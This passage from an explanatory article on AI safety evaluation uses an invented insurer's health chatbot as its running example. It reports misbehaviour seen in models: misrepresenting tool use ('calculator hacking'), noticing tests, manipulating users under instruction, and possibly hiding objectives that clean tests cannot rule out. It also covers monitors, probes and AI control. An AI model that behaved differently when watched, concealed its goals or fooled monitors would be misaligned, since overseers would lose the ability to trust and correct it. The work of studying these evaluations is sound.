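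Replay's forecasts of the rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes. For that release, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower. It had a clearer advantage where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about in advance. There, it was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons.

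The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The test replayed real questions, but the software that generated the answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they attribute most of the largest errors to those differences. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

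Replay came much closer than traditional tests to hiding that the model was being tested. All three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real traffic. Realistic replay is harder when the model uses tools, because replaying a request to edit a file, for example, requires a copy of the file. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated session chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since warned that better models may notice smaller inconsistencies.

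The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the two could agree even if the graders overlooked some kind of deception. More data wouldn't fix this. Replay also keeps the old model's side of the conversation, so if the insurer's new chatbot would have alarmed a member in its first reply, the replay won't contain her response. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

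Outside testers rarely have a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a single decision.

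Privacy protections can also change what a test measures. The OpenAI study left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. A health insurer that removed ages and addresses from its members' messages might lose the facts that determine the right advice, such as a member's distance from the nearest hospital. The insurer could instead replace them with similar invented details.

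### Releasing in stages

The insurer could also offer the new chatbot to 1% of members first and widen access if the results are good. This tests the finished product on real messages in conversations of natural length, with no test for the model to detect. The insurer should choose the members at random, because volunteers may be younger or more comfortable with technology than other members.

An insurer that replaces its chatbot should keep the old one running for comparison. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those periods may explain some of this. Either way, an insurer that compared the new chatbot in March with the old one in February could mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the switch.

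Monitoring at this scale needs an automated judge. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for safety after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers say the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

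These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. False positives also matter, as they do with any judge of rare harm. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the same rates apply, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. A slower, more accurate judge should therefore review the flags before the insurer counts them.

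OpenAI points out that safeguards which block bad behaviour also limit what monitoring can reveal about the underlying model, and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. Some failures are too serious to wait for, so OpenAI uses auditing agents to look for them before release. The insurer should likewise search for fatal advice about chest pain before even 1% of its members can receive it.

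## From harmful outputs to harm in a social setting

Once the new chatbot is in use, the insurer can record every reply. But even a complete record, judged without error, wouldn't show which members came to harm, because harm also depends on what people do after reading a reply.

### Hazards and harms

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a hazard, a harm and a risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a bottle of bleach. The harm is the chemical burn when somebody spills it. The risk is how likely the burn is and how bad it would be. In these terms, behavioural tests count hazards. The harm rate, despite its name, is the rate at which a model produces text that could hurt someone.

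A harmful output doesn't always cause harm. Suppose the chatbot tells a member that he can safely take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. He is a retired pharmacist, so he ignores the advice and isn't hurt. The judge is still right to record the output as harmful.

Harm can also follow from an output that the judge passes. Suppose a woman with an ache in her jaw and back asks a chatbot what a heart attack feels like. It replies that most people feel pressure in the chest, and that anyone who does should call an ambulance. The reply is true and would help most readers, but she feels no pressure in her chest, takes this to mean she isn't having a heart attack, and goes to bed.

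Other harms appear only across many replies. Suppose the chatbot answers 20,000 members a week who ask about mild symptoms and, to be cautious, sends an extra 5% of them to an emergency department. Each reply is defensible, but together they add 1,000 visits a week, and other patients wait longer.

A simple formula shows how much of the harm a test can miss. Let h be the harm rate for members with urgent symptoms, f the share of people who follow a harmful reply, and m the share who delay care after misreading an acceptable one. Then

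chance of a dangerous delay = h × f + (1 − h) × m

Suppose 100,000 members describe an urgent symptom. The rate of harmful replies, h, is 1%. The share of harmful replies that lead to a delay, f, is 20%, and the share of acceptable replies that do, m, is 0.5%. Harmful replies then cause 200 delays and acceptable ones cause 495. If the insurer halves h, the harm rate measured by the test also halves, but the number of delays falls by only about 14%. These numbers are invented, and a behavioural test can estimate the real value of h but not of f or m.

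### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose evaluating AI at three levels, each of which takes in more of the setting. They illustrate the levels with misinformation, and the same scheme fits the insurer's chatbot:

| Level | Misinformation | The insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the system can output | Does it produce false statements? | Does it tell people with chest pain to wait? |
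| Human interaction: what happens when people use it | Do readers believe the statements? | Do members delay going to hospital? |
| Systemic impact: what happens to institutions and society | Does the public lose trust in shared sources of news? | Do emergency departments get busier, or do members stop calling the nurse line? |

The idea comes from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each component for faults and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole plant. This works less well when people and software can interact in many ways, because parts that each work as intended can still cause an accident together. The chatbot's reply about heart attacks was accurate and the woman's reasoning was understandable, but together they were dangerous.

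Testers don't have to complete one level before starting the next, and some methods belong to more than one. For example, a red-teaming exercise tests what a model can output, and it can also measure how hard it would be for a malicious person to get that output.

The third level is the hardest to test. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, gives political polarisation as an example of an effect that may emerge only at scale. The insurer could introduce its chatbot in some regions before others and compare emergency visits. But if everyone starts using a model at once, there is no such comparison group.

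### Where existing evaluations cluster

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, AIES 2024) used the three levels to sort more than 200 safety evaluations. It covers evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 that researchers had applied to a generative AI system.

Google DeepMind (2023) reported that, in an earlier version of the review, 85.6% of evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were more common for some risks, such as loss of personal autonomy and damage to the economy or the environment.

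The great majority of the evaluations dealt only with text, while four dealt with audio and none with video. Of the 95 evaluations on toxicity and the portrayal of social groups, 23% measured whether a model associated particular jobs with men or women. Religion, age and disability received much less attention.

Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons for the emphasis on outputs. AI developers know automated benchmarks well and publish many of them when they announce a model. Outside researchers can often send prompts to a commercial model but can't inspect its training data or filters.

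The review includes only publications in English and doesn't assess their quality. It also counts each evaluation once, however often people use it. Developers can run a benchmark on every new model, but a study with human participants is expensive to repeat, so the imbalance in everyday testing may be larger than these figures show. Researchers have published large studies of human interaction since the review ended, including the two that follow.

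### Measuring manipulation and its effects

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both what a model wrote and how it affected people. They work at Google DeepMind and tested its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India).

They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat it as a harm in itself (process harm) because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It may also lead to a bad result (outcome harm) if the person changes a belief or acts against their own interests.

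Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave an opinion again. About a third learned by reading cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which was given a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of the people who chatted, Gemini was instructed to use manipulative techniques, and for the other half it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive.

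The researchers ran the experiment on three subjects, with two chances to act on each:

- On public policy, people considered a proposal such as replacing farm subsidies in India with direct payments. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus for taking part.
- On finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a real bonus.
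- On health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side that the model or cards favoured. They counted it as "strengthened" when someone already on that side, or exactly neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, a move from 40 to 15 counts as strengthened because it covers more than half the distance to 0.

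A judge model measured process harm by checking Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not.

The paper's counts and odds ratios give these shares of people whose belief flipped:

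| Subject | Read cards | Chatted, no instruction to manipulate | Chatted, with instruction to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instruction more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but the share of people who changed sides was only about 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 9, so manipulation may have helped somewhat. But a count of cues would have been a poor guide to how many people each version of the model persuaded.

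Individual cues didn't predict success consistently either. People were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make such appeals look ineffective even if they helped.

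Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual detail in a model's replies did the most to persuade people. That may explain why Gemini could change people's minds with few cues. It also means some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, since the measure of success doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

The result matters for behavioural testing because counting cues is a behavioural test. If cues reliably predicted success, a developer could count them before release instead of paying to recruit people. The count is still useful if manipulation is wrong in itself. But the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and counting cues alone can't show that.

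On health, the instruction to manipulate clearly raised the share of people who changed sides, from 41% to 55%. The judge didn't count cues in those conversations, so the study can't show whether more cues went with more success there.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. This ranking depends heavily on the comparison with the cards. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 49% of eligible people strengthened their belief on finance and 59% did so on health. With the cards alone, 17% did so on finance and 58% on health. The researchers suggest that people may have found the health cards, which supposedly came from focus groups, especially convincing. The insurer must also decide what to compare its chatbot with, since members without it might call a nurse, search the web or do nothing.

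People's actions changed less than their opinions. After reading cards, 34% signed the petition, compared with 40% after chatting with the model instructed to manipulate. The corresponding shares were 52% and 62% for investing the bonus, and 10% and 11% for buying the supplement.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US. However, these comparisons pooled the people who chatted with the model and the people who read cards. They show that people in the three countries responded differently to the experiment, but not that the model's influence on them differed.

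The count of cues is uncertain because the judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of a set made up largely of borderline cases. The count also depends on who the model is talking to. When another model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies with the instruction to manipulate and 22.3% without it, more than twice the rates with real people. A tester who relied on simulated users would therefore have got a much higher estimate of how often the model manipulates.

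Even this study does not measure harm. Nobody lost savings or took a dangerous supplement, because the researchers could not ethically let that happen.

### Medical advice with and without people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of decision the insurer's members make. They gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of the participant's own choice.

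Bean and colleagues observe in the *Nature Medicine* version of their paper that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But people using the models did not perform as well. They summarise their results by saying that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, but a person with chest pain has to decide which facts to mention.

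Small losses at each step can add up. In an invented example, a chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts, and 40% of the time when one is missing. If half of members leave something out, the chatbot gives the right advice to 67.5% of them overall. If 70% of those who get the right advice follow it, only about 47% of all members act on the right advice. The insurer could improve the result without changing the model's medical knowledge, for example by having the chatbot ask about other symptoms before it answers.

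The researchers also concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations do not predict the problems that arise with human users. Tests in which an auditing agent plays a worried member may have the same limitation, because the agent may describe its symptoms more clearly than a real member would, or follow advice more readily.

Random assignment is a major strength of the study because it makes the groups comparable. But the participants responded to written scenarios, and someone in real pain might give more detail or be too frightened to explain clearly. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, although a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

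### Bringing the setting into the test

The cheapest way to take account of the setting is to write down how an output could lead to harm. Derczynski and colleagues propose doing this on a RiskCard, a short form that describes one risk and can apply to many models. It records who could be harmed and in what way, what has to happen first, and an example of a prompt and a harmful output. The insurer's card might look like this:

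| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot discourages urgent care |
| Who could be harmed, and how | The member, through injury; the insurer, through legal claims |
| What has to happen | The member has an urgent symptom, believes the reply, and delays care |
| Example | A question about a tight chest, answered with advice to wait until Monday |
| Evidence | A documented case or a realistic scenario |

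The conditions for harm listed on the cards vary a great deal between risks. According to the card for hate speech, reading the text is enough to harm the reader, but the publisher is at legal risk only if it publishes the text without disavowing it. According to the card for a leak of a product's confidential instructions, harm occurs only if an outsider extracts the real instructions, recognises them and uses them.

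To use the cards, an organisation chooses the ones that fit its product, selects suitable assessors, and has them try to produce each failure by hand. Derczynski and colleagues prefer manual work partly because automatic classifiers become outdated. For example, some classifiers marked any message containing "toot" as profane, which caused errors on Mastodon, a social network where posts are called toots.

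Using the cards mainly takes assessors' time, and the researchers have published a starter set in English. A card can help the insurer notice that harm depends on whether a nurse is available, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how often members believe a bad reply.

A second approach is to test the whole application. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran pilots in 2025 that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The testers worked on applications in real use, so their findings could reflect the product's own instructions and documents. Testers need access to each product and a new specification for it, and the results may not apply to another company's chatbot. An application test that only scores replies also remains at the capability level.

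Field testing also examines how people use the system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system under partly controlled conditions, in several sessions over days or weeks. The evaluators randomly assign participants to different versions of the system, keep logs, and ask participants what they did afterwards. Repeated sessions can reveal changes that a single conversation can't, such as users checking the chatbot's advice in the first week but not in the third.

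Schwartz and colleagues propose using red teaming to find failures and field testing to measure to what extent they occur in regular use. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a similar combination in its ARIA programme, which it launched in 2024 with model testing, red teaming and field testing.

Tests with people need large samples. Suppose 10% of people using the insurer's old chatbot would delay urgent care, and the new one reduces this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the insurer needs about 1,350 people in each group. At $15 per person, paying participants would cost about $40,000. The insurer would also need staff to run the test and rules to protect participants. By contrast, it can send several thousand prompts to a model in an afternoon.

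*Reality Check* proposes a wider system of such tests but has no experimental results of its own. Schwartz and colleagues want stakeholders to help define the problem before testing starts, and they suggest testing hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society. They acknowledge that this work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking. They also caution that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal effects on democracy or employment, so field tests would leave much of the third level unmeasured.

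### The case for testing the model alone

There is good reason to keep testing models apart from their setting. An AI company may supply the same model to an insurer, a bank and a games studio, and it can't foresee every product its customers will build. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to decide which users and institutions to include in an evaluation.

Early tests can also prevent duplicated work. If the AI company finds that its model plays down chest pain and corrects this before release, every health product built on the model can benefit. Otherwise, each customer has to find the problem separately, and some won't test for it.

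Models are easier to compare under fixed conditions. When two insurers report different numbers of complaints, the cause could be their models, their members or their complaints procedures. A benchmark removes most of the differences that don't come from the models. A randomised study with people can also compare models fairly, but few developers could afford to repeat one for every version of a model.

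A model also has some properties before it is put to any particular use. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* separates what evaluators can examine in a base system from what they can examine only in society. Its seven categories for the base system include bias, privacy, unequal performance and environmental costs.

Model tests are best suited to outputs that would be dangerous almost anywhere, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. It takes only one capable person to misuse them, so finding out how most readers would respond is not a priority. Model tests also work well for leaks of private data and for text that harms people when they read it, such as a demeaning stereotype. The setting still affects how much harm these outputs cause, but the developer can usually see that there is a problem without knowing the setting.

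The argument is much weaker when harm depends on how people interpret or use an ordinary answer. A test of the model alone can't establish whether members will leave out symptoms, trust the chatbot too much or give up valid claims. It also can't measure the burden on emergency departments. Correcting the model early won't prevent these harms if its answers were already acceptable. Holding test conditions constant also removes the differences between people that help cause these harms.

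Rauh and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose models map the steps users might take in hypothetical products, starting with high-risk ones. An AI company could do this for a health chatbot before any insurer becomes a customer. It might find that people mention other symptoms only when asked, and tell whoever builds the product. The insurer would still need to test its own chatbot with its own members, because the AI company can't know how they describe their symptoms or whether they can reach a nurse at the weekend.

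## Reporting a result and matching the claim to the evidence

Someone at the insurer has to summarise the testing in a few lines for a regulator, a doctor or a member. "The chatbot passed our safety tests" could describe careful or careless testing, so readers need enough detail to tell which.

### What a reader needs

Kaur proposes a template that a company would fill in for each harm and each model before it cites a clean result as evidence of safety. Most of the entries are numbers the company already has, such as the number of independent tests, harmful outputs, and replies per prompt, and the upper bound on the harm rate. Others describe how good the search was, including how often it finds the fault in a model that has it. The company then states the strongest claim its test design supports. If the harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants the company to say so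 and name the other evidence it relies on.

Feffer and colleagues list questions about the decisions behind red-teaming results. Before the exercise, the organisers should explain why they chose this vulnerability over others and how much risk they would accept. They should also describe the team's likely blind spots, what its members gain by taking part, and whether the team's resources match those of a real attacker. Afterwards, they should say who will see the findings, who is responsible for fixing the problems, and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

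Reporting on the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined fell well short of this. Only half of the organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Organisers usually disclosed costs when the testers were crowdworkers, but not when the testers were experts. Some had a good reason for secrecy, because publishing an attack on a public model can help other attackers. But a company can still publish the number of prompts it sent without publishing the prompts themselves.

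### Entries that are often missing

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and tests. None of the disclosures described how closely related the tests were.

Readers need to know the number of tests to judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. Its share of harmful responses was therefore nearly three times as high, at about 2.2% compared with 0.8%. This difference could easily be due to chance if each model gave 200 independent responses, but almost certainly not if each gave 2,000.

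Readers also need to know how the company chose its tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is too large to be chance even with 100 independent prompts. However, if OpenAI had collected the jailbreaks by attacking Sol, they would work better on Sol, and Astra might be just as vulnerable to new ones. Kaur's template therefore has an entry for success rates on kinds of attack the developer has held back.

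A developer can report dependence between tests simply, by giving the number of tests, the number of topics they cover and the correlation between results within a topic. Anthropic says that its test of political even-handedness for Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, or nine pairs per topic. If results within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,350 pairs would provide about as much information as 750 independent pairs. Readers can make this estimate only because Anthropic published the numbers of pairs and topics, and they would still need the actual correlation to make it accurate.

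The configuration matters a great deal to a business that builds on another company's model. In its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat product. An insurer that rents the same model writes its own instructions, so it may not benefit from that change.

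A refusal rate can also depend on when it was measured. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusals after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Readers need to know whether any refusal rate for these models was measured before or after that adjustment.

A complete report can still be wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Li and colleagues warn that readers can't reliably detect faults like this from the reported numbers. With a dated correction, people who relied on the old scores can at least see that they need to look again.

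### An invented evaluation from start to finish

The following evaluation is invented, but it shows how the entries work together. The insurer has fixed 2% as the highest harm rate it would accept, and its tester fills in this form:

| Entry | The insurer's evaluation (invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm and scoring rule | A reply to an urgent symptom is harmful if it tells the person to wait or fails to urge prompt medical help |
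| System | The finished chatbot, with its standing instructions, clinic tool and filter |
| Source of the tests | Two nurses wrote 100 scenarios; a language model wrote ten variants of each |
| Unit and attempts | One reply to one message, with one attempt per message |
| Result | The judge flagged 30 of 1,000 replies |
| Judge error | Flags 90% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones |
| Dependence | A correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same scenario |
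| Languages and exclusions | English only; no longer conversations; no messages written for a relative |

The judge flagged 3% of the replies, but some of those flags are false. Correcting for the judge's errors gives

estimated harm rate = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1.1%

At this rate, about 20 of the 30 flags would be false.

The tester then adjusts for the related prompts. With ten variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 526 independent ones. The approximate 95% interval for the flagged share is then 1.5% to 4.5%. Applying the judge correction to both ends gives −0.5% and 2.8%. A harm rate can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0% to about 2.8%.

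This interval is calculated as if the judge's error rates were known exactly. If the 2% false-flag rate came from 10 errors in 500 harmless replies, including the uncertainty in that estimate would raise the interval's upper end to about 3.3%.

The tester can now write:

> We estimate that 1.1% of the chatbot's replies to single English messages like those in our 100 scenarios are harmful under our rule. The approximate 95% interval is 0% to 2.8%, which does not account for uncertainty about the judge.

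She can't say that the chatbot meets the insurer's 2% limit, because the interval extends above it. The interval also includes zero, so she can't say from the calculation alone that the chatbot gave any harmful replies. But somebody could read the 30 flagged replies in an hour, and one confirmed failure would be enough to show that it did.

If she wants a narrower interval, she should write new scenarios instead of more variants. A hundred variants of each existing scenario would give her 10,000 prompts, but at the same correlation they would provide only as much information as about 917 independent prompts. A thousand unrelated scenarios with one prompt each would provide slightly more. If the flagged share stayed at 3%, she would need nearly 2,000 unrelated scenarios to bring the upper end of the interval below 2%, even if she knew the judge's error rates exactly.

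The same result doesn't support any of these sentences:

- "Tagalog speakers receive harmful replies less than 3% of the time." She sent no messages in Tagalog. Adding some wouldn't be enough either, because the judge's error rates come from English replies and she would have to measure them again.
- "Fewer than 3% of long conversations contain a harmful reply." She tested only the reply to an opening message. The chatbot might give way when a member says for the third time that she only wants reassurance.
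- "The chatbot harms fewer than 3% of patients with urgent symptoms." She didn't observe any patients. Some would ignore a harmful reply, while others would misread an acceptable one and stay at home.

### A system card against this standard

AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) answers several of Feffer and colleagues' questions. Unless otherwise noted, its results describe the final, publicly available version of the model. Anthropic ran the tests itself except where it names outside testers.

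Anthropic followed a different rule for dangerous capabilities. It tested several versions saved during training, including some without safety training, and many of its results come from "whichever snapshot scored highest". This is a cautious choice, since it makes the model look more capable and therefore more dangerous, but a reader can't infer the released model's score from the highest score. For tests of agents, the card says that Anthropic sampled each version "multiple times", which leaves the number of attempts behind each result unclear.

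Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards if Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level, remote research job at the company. The model's benchmark scores had become too high to rule this out easily, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The card reports that none of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools.

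Reporting the number of respondents lets a reader judge how much the survey adds. If the 16 respondents were a random sample of staff, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view. Some respondents also felt that the model might already be close to this ability if it had powerful enough tools, so the answer may depend on which tools the question assumed. The survey would also measure opinions about the model rather than its abilities, however many people Anthropic asked.

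The summary is harder to assess. It calls the model's overall safety profile "very good" and says that none of the issues "rise to concerning levels". Readers can't tell from these phrases what level would have been concerning, or whether Anthropic chose it before seeing the results.

The summaries in the cards for Anthropic's newer models are similar. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, kept "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". The phrase is useful because it specifies a single exchange as the unit, but readers have to look in the detailed results for the rate, the number of tests and the judge's errors. These are easier to find when each harm has its own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has separate sections for health, mental health and jailbreaks over several turns.

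Better reporting wouldn't remove the conflict of interest when a company tests its own product. Kaur wants independent evaluators to examine a test's design as well as its results, including whether the test is large enough and covers the right inputs to support the claim.

### What the law asks for

Some companies also have a legal duty to test. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty falls on the model's provider, so it wouldn't normally apply to an insurer that builds a chatbot on top of the model.

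The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include benchmarks, red teaming and studies with people.

Li and colleagues compare Article 55 with a voluntary US framework from NIST and a Chinese national standard. None of the three requires a particular academic benchmark. Li and colleagues read all three as calling for documented evidence, meaning reproducible records of what the company measured, how it did so and how uncertain the results are. A company therefore has considerable freedom in choosing its tests, but Kaur's template would be a sensible way to record them.

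Documents can satisfy a law even if no one can check the claims in them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the example of California's SB-53, which requires developers of frontier models to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have required an outside party to examine the model's safety.

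### Claims about hidden properties

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want assurances that no behavioural test can provide. Their main example is the assurance that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals. A model that conceals its objective in every test produces the same results as a model without one, so clean results give a company no evidence about which of the two it has, however many tests it runs.

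Kaur also warns that if a model settles on one way of behaving as soon as it infers it is being tested, the next thousand replies provide little more evidence than the first few, because they all follow from the same decision. This concern may be growing. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

To show how widespread the mismatch is, Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines and companies' own safety frameworks. For each, they compared the model access that the accepted evidence requires with the access independent testers usually have. They coded an instrument green if outsiders can routinely check the claims, amber if outsiders could partly check them under special access arrangements, and red if outsiders would need access that nobody currently gives them at scale.

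They coded Article 55 and the EU's code of practice amber and SB-53 red. Only Singapore's AI Verify framework was partly green, because it is mostly limited to properties that a tester can measure from outside, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

The review is weaker than the argument behind it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their coding also departs from their own definition, under which an instrument is green if testers have at least as much access as its accepted evidence requires. Several instruments coded amber, including the code of practice, accept evidence that requires only sending prompts and reading replies, which outside testers can routinely do. The amber coding makes sense only if these instruments also rest on an assumption about a model's hidden properties. That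 is an interpretation of the texts, and it has much less support if, as Li and colleagues read it, the law mostly requires good records.

A defender of behavioural testing can reply that most useful claims are limited in scope. The insurer can report a harm rate for single English messages without proving that its chatbot has no hidden objectives. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also accept limits on the probability of failure without demanding proof that failure is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural evidence is often adequate for such claims. But they doubt that the comparison with aircraft extends to hidden objectives, because engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions aircraft face.

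Clean audits provide no evidence against a hidden objective if the model conceals it perfectly, but they do if concealment sometimes fails. Suppose each independent audit had a 5% chance of detecting a hidden objective and never produced a false alarm. Sixty clean audits would then reduce the odds of a hidden objective to about a twentieth of what they were. The 5% is hard to establish, however, because deliberately planted objectives may be easier to find than one that arose in training. A bounded claim is therefore testable, but for hidden objectives the bound depends on an assumed detection rate that more behavioural tests can't check.

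A company can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the model can do. Researchers in AI control look for ways to deploy a model so that the risk stays bounded even if the model has bad intentions, for example by having a separate system approve its actions. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to their proposal, because it supports a claim about the deployment rather than the model.

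### Evidence from inside the model

For claims about the model itself, Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to examine its internal workings. They propose combining three methods:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a particular concept, such as deception, is present.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input. If the output changes, that part probably helped to cause it.
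- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

These methods can reveal things that the replies don't show. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes of reasoning models showed that an internal tendency to refuse a harmful request dropped sharply just before the model wrote its answer. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded compliance and missed the earlier tendency to refuse. In another, a probe caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%. As with any judge of rare harm, though, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare.

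In one exercise, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But the successful teams had more access as well as better tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

Interpretability methods are not yet mature enough to support a safety claim on their own. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. As a result, a probe meant to detect deception may instead detect something that accompanies it. Several recent studies found that sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for separating these overlapping concepts, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. A company could also train a model to produce the internal pattern that a probe is meant to detect. Seth and Sankarapu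 use three methods because it is harder to satisfy all of them by accident or by design, but they concede that the result could be a new kind of false assurance.

Developers have begun to use evidence from interpretability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic says it "experimented with" several interpretability methods when assessing the model's alignment. Anthropic has full access to its own model, whereas outside testers mostly see only prompts and replies.

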